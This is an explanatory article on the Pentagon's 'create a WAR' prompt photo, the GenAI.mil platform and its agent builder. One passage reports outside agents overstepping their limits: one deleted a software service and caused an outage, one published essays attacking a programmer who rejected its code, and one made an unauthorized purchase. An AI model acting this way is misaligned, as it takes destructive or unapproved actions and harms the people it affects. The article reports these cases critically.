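# The Pentagon's "create a WAR" AI prompt of July 2026

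## Background: how generative AI reached the department's staff

In late July 2026 the US Department of Defense published a picture of a laptop on which someone was asking an AI system to help build an agent "to create a WAR". Some viewers took the word literally. The department replied that WAR stood for Weekly Action Report, a routine summary of a unit's work that week.

According to the department, the person in the picture was using GenAI.mil, an internal website that gives staff access to commercial language models. These are AI systems that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in answer to a written request, called a prompt. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all run on such models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, calls their output "convincing but not always correct".

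An AI agent is a language model with standing instructions, and often files and tools, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Agents help office staff mostly with recurring jobs, which they can explain once instead of every time, as they would with an ordinary chatbot. Staff on GenAI.mil build agents by describing them in ordinary language in Agent Designer, a tool in the site's version of Gemini.

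### The department's two names

The department is called both the Department of Defense and the Department of War, and the word "war" in the second name caused the trouble. The United States had a War Department from 1789 until 1947, when it became the Department of the Army. The larger organisation above it was named the Department of Defense in 1949. President Donald Trump revived the old name on 5 September 2025 with Executive Order 14347. According to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026), officials may use "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles, but every reference to the Department of Defense in existing law stands until Congress changes it.

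Congress has taken steps to change the department's legal name but has not finished. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the new name into its draft of the annual defense bill, according to *Senate committee backs Department of War name change* (Stassis, 2026). The full House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (Freking, 2026). Three months later the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still urging lawmakers to keep the clause in the final bill. The Congressional Budget Office had warned that renaming the department by statute could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on how the department carried it out. As of 24 November, a formal change still required an act of Congress, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after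 Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). The legal name at the time of the picture was therefore the Department of Defense, although the department's press releases had been using "Department of War" since before GenAI.mil opened.

The office in charge of the department's AI programs, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), was also renamed in 2026. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and on 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new term doesn't reflect a technical advance. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities, but Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026)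 explains that the order gives the new term the same legal definition that "artificial intelligence" already had. The office's programs and contracts continued, but its public website became less informative. Vincent found that by late November the leadership page listed only two posts.

### The launch of December 2025

The department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model for public agencies. Many staff learned of it from a pop-up on their work computers, which carried a link and the line "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their machines. Others suspected a cybersecurity test, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the department's own news service.

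By the next morning, posters in the Pentagon and an email from the secretary, Pete Hegseth, had settled the matter. A photograph in the Department of War's *This Week in DOW* (2025) shows one of the posters on a column in a public hallway, with a pointing man and the same slogan, in the style of the old Uncle Sam recruiting posters. Hegseth's email said he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the tool and work it into their routines immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day", he wrote. The department also offered free training.

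Hegseth listed the uses as writing documents, answering questions, doing research and formatting content. The site could also search the web through Google and draw on documents that users supplied, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model with the prompt, so the answer doesn't rely only on the model's training. In the launch announcement, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department claimed that these features would "ensure outputs are reliable". That claim was too strong, because retrieval reduces invented facts but doesn't eliminate them. The site displayed a reminder to double-check everything the tool produced.

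The announcement and Hegseth's accompanying video were full of military language. Hegseth called the website the future of American warfare and promised a "more lethal" force. *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, compared those phrases with the tasks he named and described the tasks as basically office work. They were research, document formatting, and the analysis of video and images. Judging by the launch, that description was fair. The department was therefore already using the language of combat to advertise a clerical tool more than seven months before the picture.

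### The January 2026 strategy and the spread of the platform

In January 2026 the department released its AI Acceleration Strategy, which the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) describes. The strategy has seven projects in three areas: warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations (the military's term for running the organisation itself). Under warfighting, the department wants to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI, use AI in battle management and decision support (the aim of a project called Agent Network), and develop military simulations faster. The intelligence work is meant to help the department use technical information about foreign equipment to develop new American weapons more quickly. Enterprise operations include GenAI.mil, which is meant to give the whole department access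 to commercial models.

The strategy puts a website for drafting documents and a program for managing battles under one heading, "AI-first". The two carry different risks, though an outsider might easily confuse them. Paperwork and operations also overlap somewhat. A Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to help write operations orders for the region covering Central and South America. The work took about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months. The official presented this as a success but gave no measure of the orders' quality.

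Within two months of GenAI.mil's launch, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had formally made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime. In May the CDAO added a GenAI.mil Task Force to help units build AI into their work. Its early clients included the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*).

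Agents spread along with the platform, and a senior official said staff had created 100,000 of them by April. In June the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office wrote of "hundreds of thousands", but around the start of July its head, Cameron Stanley, put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000 (Executive Gov, 2026). The larger figure may include abandoned agents or copies of the same one. Even by the lower count, building an agent was not unusual in the department by July 2026.

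### Which models were available in July 2026

Of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, only Gemini was available on GenAI.mil in early 2026. Some accounts treat the other two as part of the platform from that time, probably because of two announcements on 9 February. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* described the rollout in the future tense, saying that ChatGPT "will be made available". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) said the company was "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil", which a quick reader could take to mean that several companies' models were already running there.

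Reports from the following months show that they were not. In late May, CDO Magazine (2026) still listed ChatGPT and Grok as plans. In mid-June, DefenseScoop (2026) said the department had yet to integrate either product. On 2 July, Kelley (2026) again reported planned additions in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

Security work accounts for at least part of the delay. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), engineers began building a version of ChatGPT that could handle sensitive information in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. A former defense official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment for the model by finding computing power, tracking users and their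 security conditions, and assembling the data the model will use. The National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might break in or the model might get out.

The department launched both ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, so anyone who built an agent on GenAI.mil in July was working with Gemini. Nextgov published its report before the day's announcements were complete, so it covered only ChatGPT and noted that no one had announced a deployment of Grok. Vincent reported both launches the same day, and the department's news service confirmed them the next morning in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department credited Grok to Starshield AI, although earlier announcements had named Elon Musk's company xAI.

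The department originally planned to offer staff a fourth model, Anthropic's Claude, but never did. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. In early March it designated the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported.

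### How many people use it

Officials have published many figures for GenAI.mil that measure different things, though people often compare them directly. Most are running totals of everyone who has ever used the site, including people who tried it only once. Two figures from September are not running totals. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported an estimate of near-daily users, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count.

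| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | People using generative AI in the department, probably on older in-house tools | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February 2026 | Over 1 million | Unique users in the two months since launch | Department of War |
| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users", a running total | DefenseScoop |
| Early May | Over 1.3 million | People who have ever used it | Washington Examiner |
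| 12 June | 1.5 million | Personnel using it, with no period given | DefenseScoop |
| June | Over 1.6 million | People who have ever used it | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Users, with no period given | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who have ever used it | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | "Power users", active nearly every day | Harper |
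| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in a single week | Graham |

Accounts differ on what the starting figure of 80,000 users refers to. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, said in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) presents this as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch. But in September Michael's deputy, James Mazol, used the same figure for the people who were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, on what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Mazol's account is more specific, and it fits the fact that GenAI.mil did not exist before 9 December. If he is right, the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million compares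 the use of a few experimental tools with the use of a website that the secretary had told everyone to open.

The Next Web also described Michael's 1.5 million as "daily users". That cannot be right if Mazol's estimate is even roughly accurate. Three months later, when the total was larger, he put the number of near-daily users at about half a million, roughly 30 percent of those who had tried the site and a sixth of the department's three million personnel. Other figures also suggest that most people used it lightly. In May, CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per person over five and a half months, some eight a month. Heavy users raise that average, so many of the others must have entered very few prompts.

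The last row of the table conflicts with the rest, because two million people cannot have used the site in one week if only 1.7 million had ever used it. Mazol may have repeated an old total, since his number matches the early July total and leaves out anyone who joined when ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Or the weekly count may have covered something other than individual people, such as log-ins, or included the same person once for each model. For July 2026, the safest statement is that about 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once and a much smaller number relied on it.

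### What information the platform may hold

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Staff may enter controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which officials may not freely release. The department assigns its cloud systems an "Impact Level" based on the sensitivity of the data they can hold, and GenAI.mil has Impact Level 5. Vincent describes this as the highest authorization for unclassified systems that store and process sensitive data. Secret and top secret material belongs on separate networks. Users need a government identity card and a connection to the department's unclassified network to reach the site, and a green banner across the top of the page is meant to remind them what they may enter.

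The models run separately from their public versions. A defense official told Nextgov that controlled information "cannot be on a commercial model", so engineers build a separate environment for it. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT data stays inside that environment and that OpenAI does not train its models on it.

These limits would have allowed the person at the laptop to summarize a unit's week, provided the summary left out anything secret, but not to write a classified war plan. When ChatGPT arrived in August, officials from both OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. In May the department had announced separate agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies to use their products on classified networks. In September Mazol said that the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret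 and top secret networks, and to special access programs, which are even more tightly restricted.

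## 21 July 2026: building an agent to write a weekly report

According to the department, the picture came from a training session on 21 July 2026 at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam, a shared Navy and Air Force base in Hawaii. Newsweek reported most of the details, and other outlets repeated them. *‘যুদ্ধ কী করে বাঁধাতে হবে’* ("How to start a war"), a 1 August retelling in the Bangladeshi newspaper Daily Naya Diganta, reports that the session produced more than 20 custom agents to make the daily work of Navy staff easier. A defense official said that naval officer Lieutenant Commander Brandon Mizuhara was building an agent there to write his office's weekly report.

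The figure of 20 agents is a little uncertain because the same article has at least one other figure wrong. It says the department's AI strategy reaches more than 300,000 service members, but GenAI.mil alone is open to about three million people. Still, 20 agents is plausible for one session, because a simple agent takes only minutes to make. It isn't clear whether the Navy staff made the agents themselves or the trainers made them for them.

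A better-documented workshop took place two days later at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. Highland reports in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* that every seat was full and latecomers stood along the walls taking notes. The instructors taught people how to write prompts, then how to build an agent around a single official document, such as the rules on uniforms. A supervisor with a question about uniforms could then ask the agent instead of paging through the rules. The hope was that every squadron would get the same answer. The instructors also told attendees that users remained responsible for checking whatever the tools produced.

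### Who ran the session

Accounts of the Hawaii session refer only to an "AI task force". International Business Times UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026) is tagged "AI Task Force Hawaii", which doesn't identify the group either. The most likely candidate is the GenAI.mil Task Force, which the CDAO set up in May to bring AI into military units.

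The task force was probably the GenAI.mil Task Force, but this is not certain without its full name. The GenAI.mil Task Force builds agents for a unit's daily work, and on 21 July it was about two months into its pilot program. The office of the chief technology officer, Emil Michael (the CTO office), published the picture, and Michael's research and engineering office had already publicised the task force's work at another base. But the Navy could have had an AI task force of its own, and Google also holds regular training sessions on GenAI.mil with the CDAO.

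The CDAO announced the GenAI.mil Task Force on 20 May as a 180-day pilot (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). If the 180 days ran from the announcement, the pilot was due to end in mid-November. Its leaders are Army Captain Ryan Hetrick, who previously worked on AI at US Cyber Command, and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh, a former decision analyst with a master's degree in econometrics.

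It places technical experts inside a unit to look for tasks that AI could take over or speed up. In a class, staff learn about a tool and then have to find a use for it on their own. An expert who sits with a unit can see which reports people write every week, where the information comes from and who has to approve the result. The CDAO also wants successful tools to spread beyond the unit that first tried them. A one-day session like the one in Hawaii could be a shortened form of this method or one day of a longer stay.

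Before Hawaii, the task force had worked at Fort Bragg in North Carolina with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. The research and engineering office wrote on LinkedIn that the aim was to cut workflows there "from days to minutes", Collins reported. The claim is hard to assess because it came without a list of tasks or any measure of the quality of the results. In June the team worked with the White House task force for the football World Cup. According to Hetrick, the team came first among 57 at WarHacker, a competition to build military software.

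The task force's remit is wider than office work. In its announcement, the CDAO said the experts would bring AI into "live mission workflows" and support decisions on the battlefield. So even if the task force was in Hawaii, its presence alone would not prove that the agents were clerical. The tool they were using is better evidence for that.

### How Agent Designer works

Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026. Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), presented it as a way to automate repetitive administrative tasks without programming. Its examples were notes to read before a meeting, lists of action items from a call, nominations for employee awards, and checklists that break a large project into steps. The Department of War's notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, added after-action reports (accounts of what went well and badly in an operation or exercise),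 memos based on images, and the analysis of financial data. The tool came with several ready-made agents.

The most detailed instructions for the tool come from Google Cloud, the division that sells it to businesses. They describe the commercial version, so some buttons and features on GenAI.mil may differ. The process has five steps:

1. The user clicks "Create agent" and types a description of the task into a chat box. At this point the user can also attach files and choose which data sources the agent may draw on.
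2. Gemini turns the description into a first version of the agent. The most important part is a set of standing instructions, which tell the model what to do each time someone uses the agent.
3. The user adds any reference material that the agent should always have at hand, such as a template for the finished report.
4. The user tries the agent out in a preview window. If the result is too long or leaves something out, the user can type a correction in the chat box or edit the instructions directly.
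5. The user clicks "Create" and the agent is ready. Colleagues can use it too if the user shares it with them.

Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* explains that the screen for building an agent has two halves. The user describes and corrects the agent in a chat on the left. The right half shows a preview, a diagram of the agent's steps and, in the commercial version, a schedule for running it automatically. The user can also have a main agent hand parts of a larger job to "subagents", each with its own instructions, though a weekly report doesn't need them.

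Journalists and officials often call this "vibe-coding", meaning that someone describes software in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. The phrase makes building a simple agent sound grander than it is, because the user ends up with a form containing a name, a summary, some instructions and a choice of model. Kelly wrote that staff can "train and build" agents, but these steps don't retrain the model. Each agent runs on a ready-made Gemini model, and its instructions and files adapt the model to the task.

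Each time someone uses the agent, the software sends the model the standing instructions, the reference files and the user's new message. Google Cloud explained in a later version of its instructions, after renaming the tool Workflow Builder, that the full text of the attached files goes to the model at every turn, up to a combined limit of 800,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit is roughly 600,000 English words. For larger collections, Google advises connecting a separate store of documents. A week of office notes is far below the limit, so the model would receive all of them, and any mistakes wouldn't be caused by a failure to find the right page.

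Most of the user's work is writing the description. Google warns against requests like "Create an agent for sales emails" and recommends stating what the agent should produce, how long the result should be and what to leave out. It also suggests telling Gemini to ask questions before it starts.

Lieutenant Colonel Raymond Ragan taught soldiers much the same thing at an Army Reserve class in New Jersey in April, according to *361st TPASE commander leads AI in Army public affairs operations class* (Rayno, 2026). In his five-part prompt, the writer gives the model a role, supplies the background, makes the request, sets the limits and tells the model to interview the writer before answering. Ragan thought the last part was important because the model's questions might raise something the writer hadn't considered.

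The CTO office published the picture six days after the Hawaii session. The prompt in it was the kind of request a user types in the first step.

### What an agent can and cannot reach

An agent on GenAI.mil works from the user's message, the attached files and any data sources that an administrator has connected. The commercial version can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and the project-tracking program Jira, but the department has said only that GenAI.mil agents can take in "various data sources". An agent might therefore be able to collect the week's notes from a shared folder, or the user might have to paste them in.

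GenAI.mil's limits also apply to its agents, which may handle controlled unclassified information but nothing secret. Some organisations add their own rules. The Coast Guard, for example, tells staff to use DHSChat instead for personal data, law enforcement material or security details. A weekly report can easily contain personal data, such as the name of someone on sick leave.

The word "agent" also covers systems with far more power than this. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) described several that had gone wrong outside the military. An Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent published essays attacking a programmer who had rejected its proposed code change. A third, which ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation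 5 for "marketing purposes".

Those agents could delete, publish or buy things without asking anyone. An agent that only drafts a report can do no worse than write something false that a person then believes. Access to email or other software would make it riskier, so an agent's risk depends more on what it can connect to than on what its makers call it.

Asked about such risks, a defense official pointed Breaking Defense to the platform's security authorization, which "demonstrates that it meets rigorous security controls". But the authorization is about protecting the department's information, and an agent that does this can still get the facts wrong. Another official, Robert Malpass, mentioned a team that tests the reliability of work involving AI. With more than 100,000 agents, most of them made by ordinary staff, a central team can hardly test each one, so in practice the person who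 uses an agent has to check its work.

### An invented example

The office, notes, instructions and report in the following example are invented, and none of them comes from the Hawaii session.

A small computer-support office on a naval base sends the base commander a report every Friday. During the week of 3 August, a petty officer keeps these notes:

1. Mon: closed 14 of 17 laptop repairs, other 3 waiting for parts
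2. Tue: security refresher class, 22 people came
3. Wed: backup test for shared drive moved to Fri 1400, contractor doing it
4. Thu: drafted check-in list for new arrivals, sent to admin for comments
5. Fri morning: ordered 6 docking stations, due 18 Aug

The petty officer has already built an agent for the report. The request was for something that turns rough notes into a short list of the week's accomplishments, and Agent Designer drafted these standing instructions:

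> You write the weekly report of a computer-support office. The user will paste rough notes. Write one line for each note, in the same order. Begin each line with a verb in the past tense. Keep all numbers exactly as they appear. Leave out people's names. Add nothing that is not in the notes.

At noon on Friday the petty officer pastes in the five notes. A few seconds later the agent produces this:

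> Weekly report, 3–7 August
>
> - Closed 14 of 17 laptop repair requests; the other three are waiting for parts.
> - Trained 22 staff in a security refresher class.
> - Completed the backup test of the shared drive on Friday.
> - Drafted a check-in list for new arrivals and sent it to the administrative office for comment.
> - Ordered six docking stations, due on 18 August.

The third line is false. The note records a plan for 2 p.m. on Friday, and it is only noon, so the model has reported a planned task as finished.

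The instructions made this mistake more likely. The petty officer asked for accomplishments, and the agent's instructions require every line to begin with a past-tense verb. A correct line was possible ("Moved the backup test to Friday afternoon"), but "completed" fits the pattern of the other lines better. The last instruction, to add nothing, didn't prevent the mistake. The test, the drive and the day are all in the notes, and the only addition is the claim that the test took place.

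The commander would be unlikely to notice the error, because the line is well written, the numbers around it are correct and a backup test on a Friday is ordinary. Someone in the office can catch it before the report goes out by comparing each line with the note behind it and checking whether the note describes something that has already happened. With five notes, this takes about a minute. If nobody does it and the contractor then cancels, the commander will believe that the office has tested its backups when it hasn't. The mistake could also last, since nobody would have a reason to put a "completed" test on next week's list.

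The petty officer can improve the agent as well. New instructions could tell it to use separate headings for finished and planned work, put the number of the original note after each line, and ask about anything with a date or time still to come. Ragan's advice about an interview would help here, because one question ("Has the backup test taken place?") would have been enough to prevent the mistake. Better instructions make the mistake less likely but don't rule it out. A successful test in the preview window doesn't prove much either. If the petty officer had tried the agent on a week in which every task was finished, the report would have been correct and the test wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

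Checking the report against the notes won't catch mistakes in the notes themselves. If the office closed 12 repairs but the petty officer wrote 14, the report will repeat the 14, and only someone who knows about the repairs can correct it.

The department's trainers and officials agree that a person has to check the result. An official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents prepare after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. The emphasis was on drafting, and a person was expected to review the text before submitting it. Ragan told his class, "Nothing leaves your newsroom that hasn't been personally signed off by someone." But someone can sign off on a report without comparing it with the notes, and the people with the most reason to use an agent often have little time to check its work.

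### The 100,000 agents

By mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer arrived, staff had built more than 103,000 agents, about 3,000 a day. According to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page, they built 40,000 in the first week, when the CDAO's head had expected only a handful. The same page put the total at more than half a million by about November.

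These figures count all the agents people have made, whether or not anyone uses them. The best information on use comes from the official who spoke to Breaking Defense in April, who gave a total of 1.1 million sessions and a rate of about 180,000 a week at the time. A session is one use of one agent by one person. On average, each agent had run about 11 times since the launch and was running less than twice a week. The averages are not very informative, because a popular agent can have thousands of sessions a week while many others run only once. An agent for one office's weekly report would run about once a week even if it were a complete success.

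The two session figures don't quite match. A total of 1.1 million in under five weeks is more than 220,000 a week, so 180,000 a week would mean that use had already fallen, as might happen if many people made an agent out of curiosity and then stopped using it. Or the official may have divided the total by six weeks, in which case the weekly figure doesn't show whether use was rising or falling. Neither the official's figures nor the later totals show how many agents were still in use by the Hawaii session.

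The round figure of 100,000 agents became widely known on 23 April, when Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering office, announced it at a conference. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes him as saying that creating them had taken two weeks. That is too short to match either the launch date or the other official's account.

Glassman linked the agents to a shortage of staff and presented AI as a way for fewer people to do more. The department had lost civilian employees through the Trump administration's Deferred Resignation Program, which kept federal workers on the payroll for some months if they agreed to leave. "We lost some really, really good people", he said. The war with Iran, then in an uneasy ceasefire, was also adding to the work of most of those who remained.

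Collins later wrote that the department had "deployed" the 100,000 agents to relieve this extra workload. Glassman had described a less deliberate process, in which the shortage and the new tools arrived together and staff were "innovating on their own". No one has shown that most of the agents took over the work of people who had left, and many may have been experiments.

Officials also differed on how freely staff had taken up the tools. Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, called the growth "organic" in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) and said the department didn't tell people how to use AI. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Hegseth's order to use the site every day fits Glassman's description better, though Kliger may be right that staff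 chose what to build.

As evidence of the benefits, Glassman described a team that owed Congress a report but no longer had enough people to write it. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, he said, they came back with what they called their best report in five years. Such reports are a heavy burden for the department, which submitted about 1,400 in 2020, compared with 500 in 2000. But Glassman didn't name the report, and the praise for it came from the team that produced it.

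Kliger's team gave Nextgov two examples of time savings. Someone at Navy Recruiting Command had used Gemini to build a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and the database would save an estimated ten weeks of work a year. A laboratory director had cut the time for drafting contract documents from weeks to hours. Both examples concern generative AI in general rather than agents, and the department chose them. Glassman doubted that anyone would ever have "cold, hard metrics" for all of the gains. He compared the problem to working out how much time offices saved by replacing typewriters with computers and Microsoft Word.

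## Late July 2026: the picture, the criticism and the department's answer

The CTO office posted the picture on social media on Monday 27 July 2026 to publicise the training in Hawaii. According to Daily Naya Diganta, the caption said the work was removing technological barriers and helping to make the department more precise and effective. The newspaper gave the caption in Bengali, so the original English may have differed slightly. The post called the department the "Department of War", so the word "war" appeared in the post's text as well as on the laptop in the picture.

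In its March notice, the Department of War had recommended Agent Designer for everything "from logistics to strategy", so someone who knew the tool only from such advertising had little reason to assume that the agent in the picture was for paperwork.

### What the picture showed

The picture was a photograph of a laptop with Google's Gemini on the screen. The legible part of the prompt read "I NEED HELP BUILDING AN AGENT TO CREATE A WAR", and the text after it was unreadable. Daily Naya Diganta marked the missing text with dots in square brackets. International Business Times UK ended its quotation at "WAR", which made the request look complete, although it said the prompt "appeared to read" that way.

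The missing words could have shown what "WAR" meant. If the prompt had continued with "for my office every Friday", for example, few people would have thought of an armed conflict. In an ordinary sentence, the capitals would have suggested an abbreviation, but both outlets give the whole request in capitals.

International Business Times UK misleadingly called the image a screenshot. A screenshot copies the display exactly, so the visible text is normally sharp, and the person using the computer usually takes it. In a photograph, some of the text can be too small or blurred to read.

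### How the story spread

X users began arguing about the prompt once the picture appeared. Newsweek asked the department what it meant and published an article with an official's answer. The article was out by 1 August, when Daily Naya Diganta cited it. International Business Times UK published a story on the evening of 29 July, two days after the post.

Daily Naya Diganta's account, published five days after the post, doesn't mention a correction, a deletion or a public reply from the CTO office. This is only weak evidence that the office left the post alone, since the newspaper was mostly retelling Newsweek's article.

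### The department's answer

The official told Newsweek that "WAR" stood for Weekly Action Report and that the document was standard throughout the department. The official said the picture showed a "warfighter" using GenAI.mil to create an agent that would write the report. "Warfighter" is the department's usual word for a member of the armed forces, whether or not the person is fighting. The word was an unfortunate choice in a statement meant to explain that "WAR" had nothing to do with combat.

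The official also identified the officer and said the training session took place on 21 July. A Navy photograph on DefenseScoop's topic page *GenAI.mil* supports part of this account. According to its caption, members of the GenAI.mil Task Force taught sailors of the US Pacific Fleet to build AI agents at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam on 23 July. This was very likely the "AI task force" in the reports about the picture. Both dates could be right if the training lasted several days, but one of them could be wrong.

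Daily Naya Diganta objected that the official had offered no solid proof, so questions remained about the prompt and what it called an attempt to cover it up. The complaint about proof is reasonable. The department could have released the full prompt, the finished agent or an old weekly report with the sensitive details removed, and the newspaper's account mentions none of these. But a lack of published proof isn't evidence of a cover-up. The official gave a name, a place and a date that journalists could check, when a vague denial would have been safer for someone with something to hide.

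### Who was alarmed, and who was not

The reactions fall into four groups:

- **Alarm.** Many X users asked why anyone was telling an AI system to create a war or draw up plans for one, according to Daily Naya Diganta. It didn't name any of them.
- **Amusement.** On one online forum, a reader found the literal meaning funny but thought the official's explanation reasonable. This is closer to a joke about the wording than to ridicule of the department.
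- **A guess at an abbreviation.** Daily Naya Diganta reports that many other X users suspected an acronym because they knew how the military works. A forum reader also thought first of a report.
- **Annoyance with the press.** Another forum reader accused Newsweek of writing clickbait headlines and saw no real story. The same person thought that writing such reports was one of the few military jobs that language models were good for.

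The forum readers were commenting on a summary of Newsweek's article that already included the official's answer. This may explain why they were calmer than the people on X, who had at first seen only the picture and its caption. A handful of forum comments can't show what the wider public thought.

The size of the reaction is unclear. Daily Naya Diganta described an uproar across the internet but gave no number of views, replies or shares. It said "many" people were alarmed and "many" guessed that WAR was an abbreviation, so its account doesn't show which group was larger. The known critics on X are anonymous, and their complaints are evidence of confusion among some users rather than of organized opposition.

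### Headlines and reports abroad

The International Business Times UK headline made the episode sound worse than the article did. It put Hegseth "under fire" and said the department had been "caught" asking a chatbot to help "Generate a War". The quoted phrase doesn't match the prompt, which the article gives as "create a war". "Caught" is also a strange word for something the department had published itself, as the article's first sentence points out. The website's title for sharing the story on social media was milder and more accurate: "Pentagon's AI Screenshot Raises Eyebrows with 'Create a War' Prompt".

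The article presented the picture as a new line of attack for Hegseth's critics. Hegseth had ordered staff to use AI every day, so questions about the department's enthusiasm for it were partly about him. But the CTO office published the picture, and the accounts of the post don't suggest that Hegseth chose it or knew about the prompt.

In Bangladesh, Daily Naya Diganta's translation made the prompt more alarming. Its headline used a Bengali verb that means to start or provoke a war, which is more aggressive than "create". Because the ordinary Bengali word for war, *juddho*, can't also stand for Weekly Action Report, the newspaper had to spell the English word "war" in Bengali letters and then expand it to explain the official's answer. It also printed the prompt in English.

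The newspaper was inconsistent about what had happened. In one passage it treated the episode as a social media misunderstanding that nevertheless drew attention to the military's rapid adoption of AI. It mentioned a March protest against military uses of AI on the National Mall in Washington. Elsewhere it suggested that experienced observers saw signs of a deep military conspiracy behind the picture.

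The newspaper based that suspicion on the political situation, not on anything in the photograph. The United States and Iran were exchanging attacks, and the newspaper complained that Trump kept contradicting himself. These are understandable reasons to distrust American officials, but they don't help establish what the officer was typing. The newspaper accused the Pentagon and Trump of "hiding fish under greens", a Bengali expression for a clumsy attempt to conceal something obvious.

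## Whether WAR meant a weekly report

WAR was an abbreviation for a weekly report long before the picture appeared, so the department didn't invent it to answer its critics. The official said it stood for "Weekly Action Report", but that wording is harder to find. Older documents mostly use "Weekly Activity Report".

### The abbreviation before July 2026

The closest match comes from an article by Nathan Slack, chief data officer of the 2d Theater Signal Brigade, an Army communications unit. "In every organization I've served, I submitted a Weekly Activity Report (WAR)", Slack (2025) wrote in *From Burden to Baseline*. The article appeared on 17 November 2025, three weeks before GenAI.mil opened and eight months before the picture. Slack complained that the report took several hours of a supervisor's week, because the supervisor had to search emails and chats to work out what everyone had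 done.

Slack's office was already using a language model to help write its WAR. Its engineers recorded their progress on task cards in Microsoft Planner, a program for organising work. When the report was due, team leads briefly summarised the comments on the cards in a shared document. The model then merged the summaries, made the style consistent and helped to "fill in any missing data or details". That last step is risky because the model may make up details that aren't in the notes. The office wanted the model eventually to take the comments straight from Planner and write the whole report. At least one Army office therefore wanted to automate its WAR well before the training in Hawaii.

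The Army also used the abbreviation as an ordinary noun. *From Burden to Baseline* (2025), an article on DVIDS, the military's service for distributing its own news and pictures, includes an illustration credited to Gemini. According to the caption, the office had "transformed the WAR from a cumbersome administrative task".

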